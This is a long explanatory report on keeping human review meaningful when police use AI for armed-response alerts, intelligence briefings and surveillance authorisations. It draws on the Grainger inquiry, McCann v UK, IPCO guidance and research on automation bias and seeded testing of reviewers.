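*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If one alert in 100 is real, *D* has to be more than 99 times as large as *F*. That is possible, because a two-minute delay could lead to several deaths, while most false alarms cause nothing worse than fright and wrists sore from handcuffs. But applying the same rule to 12 alerts a day would send armed police rushing into schools in one county every day, and eventually they would probably shoot somebody.

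Human review changes *p*. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 alerts include 100 real guns, and reviewers pass on 95 of the real guns and 1% of the false alarms. Police would then respond to 194 alerts instead of 10,000, and about half of the 194 would be real. But they would respond two minutes later in 95 real cases and not at all in the other five.

Officers could also set off while someone checks, much as British commanders can approve an emergency deployment after it has begun. At Kenwood the review took two minutes, and officers needed about the same time to arrive once the precinct had sent them. This approach is better suited to a call from a witness who has seen a gun than to a camera alert that is wrong 99 times in 100. It also works only if any cancellation reaches the officers before they get out of their cars.

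### The planning of an armed arrest

Commanders have hours or days to check the facts of a planned operation, but they may not use that time. No AI was involved when a Greater Manchester Police officer shot and killed Anthony Grainger in March 2012, but the case shows what people approving an operation can miss when each relies on somebody else's paperwork.

Grainger, 36, was at the wheel of a stolen Audi in a car park in Culcheth, Cheshire, with two other men. Detectives suspected the men of planning an armed robbery. As police moved in to arrest them, an officer known as Q9 fired once through the windscreen and killed Grainger. Q9 honestly believed that Grainger was reaching for a gun, but Grainger was probably reaching for the door handle. Police found no weapons in the car.

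The Anthony Grainger Inquiry's *Report into the Death of Anthony Grainger* (2019) traced that belief back to the documents behind the operation.

| What police relied on | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| An intelligence profile of Grainger | Police had written it for an unrelated investigation, and nobody checked it. It exaggerated the threat. He had no convictions for violence or robbery |
| A threat assessment and plan | Commanders had prepared them for a different threat, an overnight "hostage" robbery, under an authority they had already withdrawn |
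| A briefing that a suspect had recently been in Culcheth with a hacksaw | This was wrong, and made the hostage theory seem more likely |
| The belief that the men would rob a business that evening | They were probably there to look around or to steal a car |

In the briefing, commanders did not tell the firearms officers the most important fact, which was that police had no current intelligence that any of the men was armed or could get hold of a gun. They also did not mention that the Audi's front windows were clear. Q9 therefore thought his colleagues would be unable to see the men inside, and felt responsible for protecting his colleagues.

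A careful commander could still have sent armed officers, since the inquiry accepted that the three suspects were dangerous enough to justify armed support for the surveillance team. The commanders went wrong in what they took the authority to mean. They had decided in advance that the operation would end in arrests, and did not consider alternatives such as disrupting the men's plans without arresting them there. They also did not reconsider as the businesses closed and the last cash delivery passed without incident, or when the surveillance team lost sight of the men shortly before 7 pm. Tracking how often commanders refuse requests would not detect this kind of failure.

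The officers were also poorly prepared for the job. The tactical commander had recently failed a specialist course, and the operational commander had missed compulsory refresher training. Q9 had been on duty for more than 14 hours.

### Scrutiny after the event

Scrutiny of an armed operation comes afterwards, so it depends heavily on what commanders wrote down at the time. The commanders of the Grainger operation kept no proper record and later reconstructed their logs using what they had learned since. Prosecutors charged the chief constable under health and safety law, but the case collapsed in 2015 because a fair trial would have required them to disclose secret material. The public inquiry, which could examine the raw intelligence in private, reported seven years after the shooting.

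Judge Teague, who chaired the Anthony Grainger Inquiry, wrote that an inquiry needs hindsight to learn from an event and should set it aside only when deciding whether to blame someone. The distinction also matters when reviewing automated alerts, because an officer who reasonably trusted a false alert may deserve no blame even though the alert system needs to change.

One of his recommendations would make oversight of armed operations more like that of surveillance, by having the Investigatory Powers Commissioner audit individual operations to check how police assess, handle and pass on sensitive intelligence. The details are in a secret version of the report. According to the IOPC's *National learning recommendation accepted following fatal shooting of Anthony Grainger*, police accepted a narrower recommendation from the watchdog that commanders who learn that earlier intelligence may distort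 an officer's view of the threat should deal with it and consider whether that officer should take part at all.

### The duty to allow for error

The Anthony Grainger Inquiry concluded that Grainger died because the police force failed to authorise, plan or conduct the operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force as far as possible. That standard comes from *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995), a European Court of Human Rights judgment about shootings in Gibraltar.

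In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group. The soldiers' briefing had led them to believe that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and the car contained no bomb, although police later found explosives that the group had left in Spain.

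The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to save lives, and did not find that their actions had breached the right to life. By ten votes to nine, it found that the British authorities had breached that right through how they controlled and organised the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties. The soldiers had opened fire by reflex, with less care than the court expected even of people facing dangerous terrorists.

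The nine dissenting judges thought the majority had relied too much on hindsight. They pointed out that turning the suspects back at the border might only have let them return another day. The narrow vote shows how hard it is to judge a plan once its outcome is known, but the duty is now settled law. A commander has to ask whether the intelligence is good enough to act on and what will happen if it is wrong.

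This duty matters for software that prepares briefings. A tool that shortens "a source of unknown reliability says he may have access to a gun" to "has access to a gun" would repeat the error in Gibraltar, and the officers receiving the briefing would have no way to notice.

### Information for commanders

Nobody appears to have documented a case from 2025 or 2026 of AI advising a British firearms commander whether to deploy. Police publish little about how they run armed operations, so such a system could exist without the public knowing. *Policing and Artificial Intelligence* (Muir and O'Connell, 2025), a report for the Police Foundation think tank, describes the nearest documented uses.

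Muir and O'Connell report that before Bedfordshire had a bot to prepare its one-minute requests for authority, officers had to search several police systems and read intelligence reports for each request. The bot therefore seems to replace some of the reading as well as the typing. If officers had used it in the Grainger case, it could have copied the faulty profile into the request without anyone having to open the profile.

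Avon and Somerset Police has built more than 40 apps that search all its data for a name, an address or a number plate in seconds. The apps give officers a better idea of what they are about to face, so the force can change its deployments. The police leaders and others whom Muir and O'Connell consulted also suggested that a language model could one day write a summary for officers on their way to an incident.

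The case for such tools is strong when time is short. Muir and O'Connell imagine a woman ringing 999 because a neighbour has seen her stalker nearby. Software transcribes the call, finds that the man has a firearms licence and alerts the call handler, who might otherwise have sent an unarmed patrol. No officer could search every database during the call. Software could also have helped in Manchester by flagging that the profile came from another investigation, or that the plan was almost identical to one for which commanders had withdrawn authority the day before.

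These tools are useful because they are fast, but that speed also limits how well anyone can check them. Police interviewees told Muir and O'Connell that police data contain many errors, with names muddled and entries in the wrong boxes. A commander with two minutes cannot find out whether the licence belongs to the stalker or to another man with the same name. The summary would have to show where each fact came from, how old it was and whether anyone had confirmed it. It should also include what police do not know. In Culcheth, officers most needed to hear that there was no current intelligence of a gun in the car.

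## How can human review be kept real, and how can that be tested?

Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that researchers found the "human in the loop" often exists in name only. Several safeguards could make a reviewer's decision more than a formality. One is a summary that shows where each fact came from, which might have helped the commanders in Culcheth. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from medicine, forensic science and laboratory experiments, because no published trial appears to have tested any of them on police authorisations.

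### Judging before seeing the advice

A superintendent could read the detective's application and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's rating. The form would keep both the provisional and final decisions, so an inspector could count how often the superintendent changed the decision after seeing the rating, and in which direction.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so reviewers may resist this safeguard even if it works.

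The FBI adopted a similar rule after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Its examiners now record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. No British force is publicly known to use the method for authorisations. It would add a few minutes to each application, and some superintendents would stick to a poor first answer. It also does little when software has written the application, because the superintendent then has nothing to judge first except the original records.

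### Reasons in the reviewer's own words

A superintendent who has to name the fact that persuaded them, and the strongest point against, must find both in the file. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students on a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Having to answer for their response times did not have this effect, which suggests that judging police reviewers mainly by turnaround may not reduce their errors.

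The Office of Surveillance Commissioners, which IPCO replaced in 2017, told authorising officers to explain in their own words why they believed the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. Writing these reasons takes minutes, and European judges already treat brief reasons as evidence of thought. However, an officer can have a language model write them. A force could block pasting into the field where officers enter their reasons, but it could not stop a superintendent from retyping generated text.

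### Links to the original records

Each claim in an application could link to the record behind it and show the record's date and whether anyone has confirmed it. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error that such a link would expose. The drafting tool Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden gun had earlier threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera recording the woman had said there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the tool on a past case.

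Asking the model where it got a claim is a poor substitute for checking the source records. As Thorne pointed out in an article on the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, the model may generate its explanation the same way it generated the claim. A link can also mislead if it leads to a real record that does not support the sentence, and a fact that the software left out has no link. Opening the records takes time. The closest existing rule is California's law on AI-written police reports.

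### Software that looks for gaps

Software could point out what is missing from an application without recommending whether to approve it, since a superintendent who sees a recommendation to approve is tempted to stop reading. For the suspected cocaine dealer, it might report that officers had searched him on 17 March and that the application did not mention the search. The superintendent could then ask the detective about it.

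A superintendent may treat an empty list of gaps as a recommendation to approve, so the software should always show which records it searched, and perhaps the record that most weakens the case. If it gave too many trivial warnings, reviewers would learn to ignore them all. The software would also need access to a lot of intelligence, which is itself an intrusion.

No British force is publicly known to use such a tool on covert applications. IPCO's records of why staff return requests for communications data would be a useful starting point for a developer. IPCO improved its case-management system in 2024 to make these records more detailed.

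### Limits on daily caseload

Time pressure is easier to prevent with a workload limit than with an instruction to be careful. American law limits how many slides technicians can check for cancer cells in cervical smears. Congress tightened the rules after newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. A technician may now examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and laboratories must re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technicians judged normal.

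IPCO publishes targets for how quickly its staff should respond but no limit on how many applications one person may decide. For the invented team that needs twelve minutes per application, the limit would be 40 per person per day. If applications doubled, the team would need twice as many people or would build up a backlog, and whoever sets the budget would see the effect. Superintendents decide far fewer applications, and would benefit more from protected time away from their other duties.

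### Independence and the freedom to refuse

A reviewer outside the investigating team does not share its hopes for the case or work alongside the applicant. IPCO's staff and the magistrates who approve council surveillance have this independence, but it does not guarantee careful reading. Utah's judges were also independent of the police, but their median review took about three minutes.

Having outsiders authorise directed surveillance by police would add few applications to IPCO's total. Law enforcement bodies authorised it 5,154 times in 2024, which is less than 2% of the number of communications data applications IPCO received. But each application would take much longer to read, and an outsider would know less about local suspects. The outsider would also need access to the original records, because a summary from the force's own software would leave the review dependent on the force.

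Independence is most useful when reviewers can refuse without harming their careers. Judicial Commissioners serve fixed terms, and in most circumstances they can be removed early only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A superintendent who keeps refusing a popular squad has no such protection. A chief constable could help by treating a reasoned refusal the same as a reasoned approval, even when the suspect goes on to commit a crime.

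The form should also require as many steps to approve a request as to refuse it, unlike the one in Utah. A rota should assign the reviewer, so that detectives cannot wait for a lenient one. Neither change costs much, though the staff in Allegheny County show that extra steps do not always stop a determined reviewer.

### A second reviewer

Police already use second checks for one kind of communications data. Linking an internet address to a home or a person carries the greatest risk of a serious error, because officers may search the wrong house. A 2017 strategy therefore requires "peer reviews" of this work. IPCO says these reviews, if done diligently, can greatly reduce or even eliminate the risk, but it gives no figure for how many mistakes they catch.

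The benefit of a second reviewer depends on that reviewer not knowing what the first decided. If each catches 78% of faults and they work independently, together they catch 95%. If the second trusts the first, the pair catches little more than 78%. Under the double lock for intrusive surveillance, the judge reviews a decision that the chief constable has already made, so the second reading is not blind. A blind reading doubles the work, so it makes sense only for the most serious cases, such as a microphone in a home or an informant who is a child.

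### Logs and inspection afterwards

A full log would show what the software produced, which records the reviewer opened and for how long, and what the reviewer changed. Inspectors could then tell a careful approval from a careless one. IPCO is building a feature into its new warrants system that lets Judicial Commissioners flag a warrant for inspectors to check later. In early 2025 it carried out its first inspection using remote access to a force's records, which should cut travel time.

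Logs are useful only if someone reads them. Police must audit a sample of their facial recognition searches of recorded footage. In England and Wales, two forces audited exactly the required number and ten audited more, according to Head Topics' *Police Facial Recognition Oversight Failings Raise Public Confidence Risks*. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none. These figures add up to 43, the total number of forces, which suggests that only 12 met the minimum.

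Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office also found weaknesses at the Metropolitan Police. The regulator made 18 recommendations about the force's retrospective facial recognition searches, three of them urgent, and described its data protection officer as apparently detached from their oversight. It still rated the force "reasonable" overall. Inspection can be slow to change anything. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that IPCO had raised the underlying problem at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, several years earlier.

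### What IPCO's inspectors look for

In March 2025 IPCO (2025) announced a formal "scope of interest" in AI. It covers AI that helps police to:

- apply for covert powers;
- carry out the authorised activity;
- analyse the data they obtain;
- keep, share or delete that data.

A system counts as AI for this purpose if, for example, it operates autonomously, adapts to new information, or generates text, images or predictions. This includes ordinary office software with AI features, so it would cover Copilot if a detective used it to draft the application to follow the dealer. IPCO is mainly concerned with whether AI lets police investigate more people, and how it changes the intrusion on them and on bystanders.

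Inspectors use the scope to identify relevant systems and to structure their conversations with each force about how it uses AI. This is a sensible start, but inspectors can only learn from these conversations what the force knows about its own practice. To find out whether superintendents catch the software's mistakes, inspectors would have to compare applications with the original records or test the reviewers.

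### The proportionality aid

A month later IPCO published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) from its Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts. The aid builds on a 2023 framework from the Alan Turing Institute and sets out questions for people who commission, build, test or govern AI models that learn from data. The questions cover a model at four stages.

At the concept stage, before anyone builds or buys the model, the panel asks:

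1. Is the capability new, much larger in scale, a variant, a small improvement or a replacement?
2. Why use AI instead of fixed rules, and why should the past predict the future?
3. What harm would false alarms and misses do, and does the tool suit urgent or high-risk cases?
4. Which biases are unavoidable, which communities do they affect, and how will people learn of them?
5. How often will the owners retrain and test it, and who checks that they do?
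6. Could more intrusion during training mean less intrusion in use?
7. What could affect performance, and who may change the settings?

The development stage covers training and testing. The developers should have recorded most of the answers in a model card, a short document that describes how they built the model:

1. How sensitive is the data, including what someone could infer from it?
2. How much do people inspect the data, and should they inspect less or more?
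3. What justifies the volume of data, and what happens to any excess?
4. Is the data detailed, balanced and adequate enough, and does it match the data in real use?
5. Where did the data come from, and who vouches for it and deletes it?
6. Does the model intrude more on some protected groups for no good reason?
7. Who has access, and what protects the data from loss or corruption?
8. What assurances do outside suppliers give, and could data leak to them?
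9. How good are the labels on the training data, and do they reveal anything unnecessary?
10. Which characteristics and statistics do the tests cover, and why?
11. Is the training process transparent, including any manual changes or randomness?

Once the model is in operation, the questions concern a particular use:

1. Is this use appropriate, given the likely errors, the data and the urgency?
2. Where did the data for analysis come from, and would its handling stand up as evidence?
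3. Does the tool deliver results in stages, so that users can stop before it produces more than they need?
4. Can people understand the results and act on them?
5. Do people need to inspect the data or results, and does the volume or speed make that impossible?

The last stage is exploitation, meaning what happens to the results:

1. Who and what receives them, and does their training cover the tool's limits?
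2. Does any result feed into another model or dataset without human intervention?
3. How do people report harm that the results cause?

Nine overall questions follow, including whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers more data collection or another AI tool. The most useful question for human review is whether people can inspect the results, given their volume and speed. A force that buys a drafting tool could answer it by comparing the number of applications it expects with the minutes its superintendents have to review them.

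The panel also treats human inspection as a possible intrusion, and asks whether it is "minimal and feasible". A superintendent who opens five intelligence records to check a summary also reads about people whom the summary left out. If the authorisation would let a team watch a man's family for a month, the extra reading is usually the smaller intrusion, but forces should limit it to the records that matter to the decision.

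The panel says that the aid is neither the legal test of proportionality under the Investigatory Powers Act nor IPCO policy. Some questions will not apply to every model, and none has a correct answer. The aid gives no score or threshold, so a force can answer every question badly and still go ahead. When IPCO (2025) published the aid, it added that the panel's advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner's decision. A superintendent must therefore decide separately whether following the dealer is proportionate, however well the force has answered the questions about its software.

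### What police guidance requires

Police have their own guidance. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) puts human intervention at the core of every decision, and the College's *Data-driven technologies* covers testing and records. The rule on Copilot comes from the College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI*, a course whose slogan is "Use. Check. Own." Forces also write their own policies, such as Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026).

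| | College of Policing | Surrey and Sussex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A person who knows the tool's risks and limits | Staff must keep human challenge and oversight, and understand how the tool works |
| Language models | Copilot may support decisions, but may not produce evidential material without specific approval | Staff may not use them to support operational decisions without consultation and sign-off |
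| Checks by the user | Consider the source, sense and impact of the content | Follow a flowchart before any use |
| Tests before use | On past cases, then in real operations | Extensive tests, including for bias |
| Records | Registers that the public can see, and logs of deployments | A register for answering freedom of information requests |
| Stopping the tool | A senior person with the power to halt it | A tested process for stopping it immediately |

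The local policy is stricter on language models. A Sussex detective who wanted Copilot to summarise the intelligence on the dealer would need a data protection assessment, advice from the legal and information teams, and sign-off from the risk owner. In *Ongoing monitoring*, the College of Policing expects officers to use professional judgement about when to follow or depart from a tool's advice. That is good advice when an officer has information besides the summary to judge by, but otherwise it is little help.

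Neither the College's guidance nor the local policy specifies how long a reviewer should spend on an application, or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The College wants forces to evaluate the technology, the process around it and the outcome. A test of reviewers would fit easily into the process evaluation.

Forces can also change their own rules, although the policing minister, Jones (2026), says in *Police* that all chief constables have signed a national covenant on AI. In a November 2026 report on the Metropolitan Police, the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad called the force's internal governance impressive, but said that rules a force can relax at its own discretion are not really a constraint. She wants new laws and an independent regulator, according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*. In its October warning, the police watchdog,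 the IOPC, urged forces to design their policies around daily work, and said it would be concerning if some had no policy yet.

### A seeded test

In a seeded test, testers slip applications with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This directly measures how well reviewers catch faults, which the other safeguards are supposed to improve. The result is easy to overstate when the test is small.

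Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted faults. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score on *n* faults is (1 − *m*)^*n*. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 30 is about 4%, so a perfect score makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely but leaves lower rates quite possible. The usual 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance.

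| True miss rate | Chance of catching all 30 | Chance of catching all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | Practically none |
| 10% | 4% | Practically none |

Reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss to show that their miss rate is below 1%. If they miss one of the 300, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it below 1% would take more than 470 faults in total with no further misses.

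IPCO could run a test of this size on its communications data staff, since 300 planted applications would be less than 0.1% of a year's total. A single police force could not, because it makes too few authorisations. Even if the 43 forces had made all of law enforcement's directed surveillance authorisations in 2024, each would have made only about 120 on average. A national test could pool superintendents from all the forces, but the result would describe the average superintendent and could hide a few very bad ones.

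A reviewer who refuses everything would also get a perfect score if all the planted applications were faulty. The testers should therefore plant two versions of each application, one sound and one faulty, and send them to different reviewers. They can then measure how often reviewers refuse sound applications as well as how often they catch faulty ones.

The same test can measure how the software affects reviewers. If half of them get a machine summary and half get the original records, the difference in the share of faults they catch is the effect of the summary. Detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence would take about 290 faulty applications in each group.

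The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Clerical mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a phone number, are easy to plant and to catch, so a test made up of them would overstate how well reviewers perform. To test whether reviewers notice an omission such as the search on 17 March, the testers must also plant the missing record where a reviewer who asked for it would find it.

Tests of reviewers should also include only a few faulty applications. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If half the test applications are faulty and reviewers see them all in one afternoon, the test will make reviewers look better at catching faults than they are.

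### The ethics of planting false applications

Other fields already use fake cases to test human checks. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into scans of real bags, then notify the screener that it was a test. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reported that its investigators had invented a law enforcement agency, applied to a Pentagon programme that gives away surplus equipment, and obtained more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles. The test exposed a weakness that reading the programme's rules would not have revealed.

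Planting a false surveillance application is riskier, because an approval could lead a team to watch a real person. Testers would need to use invented people and stop every planted application before it took effect. They should also keep planted applications out of the queues for urgent cases, where even a few minutes spent on a fake could delay the search for someone suicidal.

Testing reviewers with fake applications also deceives colleagues and takes up their time. Reviewers should know that tests take place, though not when, and officers should agree before their names are used on fake applications. The fairest use of the results is training. If a single miss could lead to discipline, reviewers would start refusing anything unusual, and the tests would measure how they behave when afraid. A reviewer who repeatedly misses serious faults, however, should stop deciding applications until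 retrained.

Testing judges is also difficult, because an officer who swears a false affidavit to an American magistrate may commit a crime, and a government that secretly tests judges could appear to be pressuring them. Judicial Commissioners could consent to the test and run it themselves. For armed deployment, nobody should plant a false alert in a live system, since officers might arrive with guns drawn. Commanders can work through simulated incidents instead, with false intelligence in the briefing and a late cancellation.

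### Other ways to measure review

Testers can give the same real application to two reviewers who do not know about each other. The raw agreement rate is misleading when approvals are common. If both reviewers approve 90% of applications, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 90% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Frequent disagreement shows that the outcome depends on who is on duty. Close agreement is weaker evidence that review is sound, because both reviewers may share the same blind spot or rely on the same software.

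Reading time is easy to record and most useful for detecting approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file, such as a 2,700-word application approved in 46 seconds. It would be useless as a target, because a reviewer can leave the file open without reading it.

A force could check whether the reasons in approved applications turned out to be right by recording what each operation was expected to find and what it found. The surveillance code recommends such records but does not require them. The yield, or how often operations find what was expected, is an imperfect measure of review. Surveillance that clears a suspect has also worked, and a superintendent can get a high yield by approving only certain successes and refusing many reasonable applications. A lower yield for one neighbourhood or ethnic group than for others would be more informative, because it suggests that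 reviewers accept weaker grounds in those cases.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

These tests measure reviewers who learned the job before the software arrived. Ahmad argues that officers become experts partly by doing the work that AI now does, such as trawling through evidence and learning the language of drug dealing. New officers who never do this work may be unable to tell when a tool is wrong. Ahmad recommends that they keep doing some of it by hand, and that every AI system the force relies on should have a tested fallback.

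Relying on software could plausibly erode reviewers' skills, and evidence from medicine supports this concern. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, the share of unaided colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced AI that highlights growths. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Police have no comparable figures. Any effect in policing would also take longer to appear, because constables who now learn to summarise phone messages with software will not become superintendents until the 2040s.

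Surrey and Sussex forbid officers to use AI for assignments and exams, but the restriction does not cover ordinary casework. A force could go further by processing a random tenth of applications without AI. Officers would stay in practice, and the force would have a comparison group for measuring how the software affects decisions.

### Do the safeguards cancel the time saved?

Ministers want AI to save time, but every safeguard here except the freedom to refuse uses up some of the time saved. Thorne thinks the time spent on checking may be necessary in criminal justice.

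Drafting tools may save police little time, so requiring officers to check the drafts may sacrifice little. Fradella and White report that studies of AI-written police reports found no time saved, and that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts. A randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with such a tool wrote their reports no faster.

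Where automation does save time, the checks need not use up much of the saving. If a superintendent spent an extra half hour checking the original records behind one of Bedfordshire's one-minute requests, the force would still save nearly three and a half hours.

Nationally, too, longer reviews would take up only a small share of the time that AI is expected to save. Police.AI should free up 6 million hours a year by 2028, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. An extra half hour on each of the 5,154 directed surveillance authorisations would take about 2,600 hours, and an extra five minutes on each communications data application that IPCO received in 2024 would take about 27,400 hours. Together that is 0.5% of the expected saving, and it would be below 5% even if Police.AI saved only an eighth of the time expected.

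Police forces would save the hours, but IPCO would have to pay for about 16 more full-time staff to provide the five minutes, even though its budget has been falling. Unless some of the saving goes to the reviewers, the objection will hold for them.

Safeguards can also be concentrated where they matter most. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, software decided which breast scans needed two readers and which needed one. The reading work fell by 44%, and the doctors found at least as many cancers as when two readers checked every scan. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, but no similar test can confirm that following a man's sister was proportionate, so a force that used software to pick applications for full review would still have to fully review a random sample of the rest.
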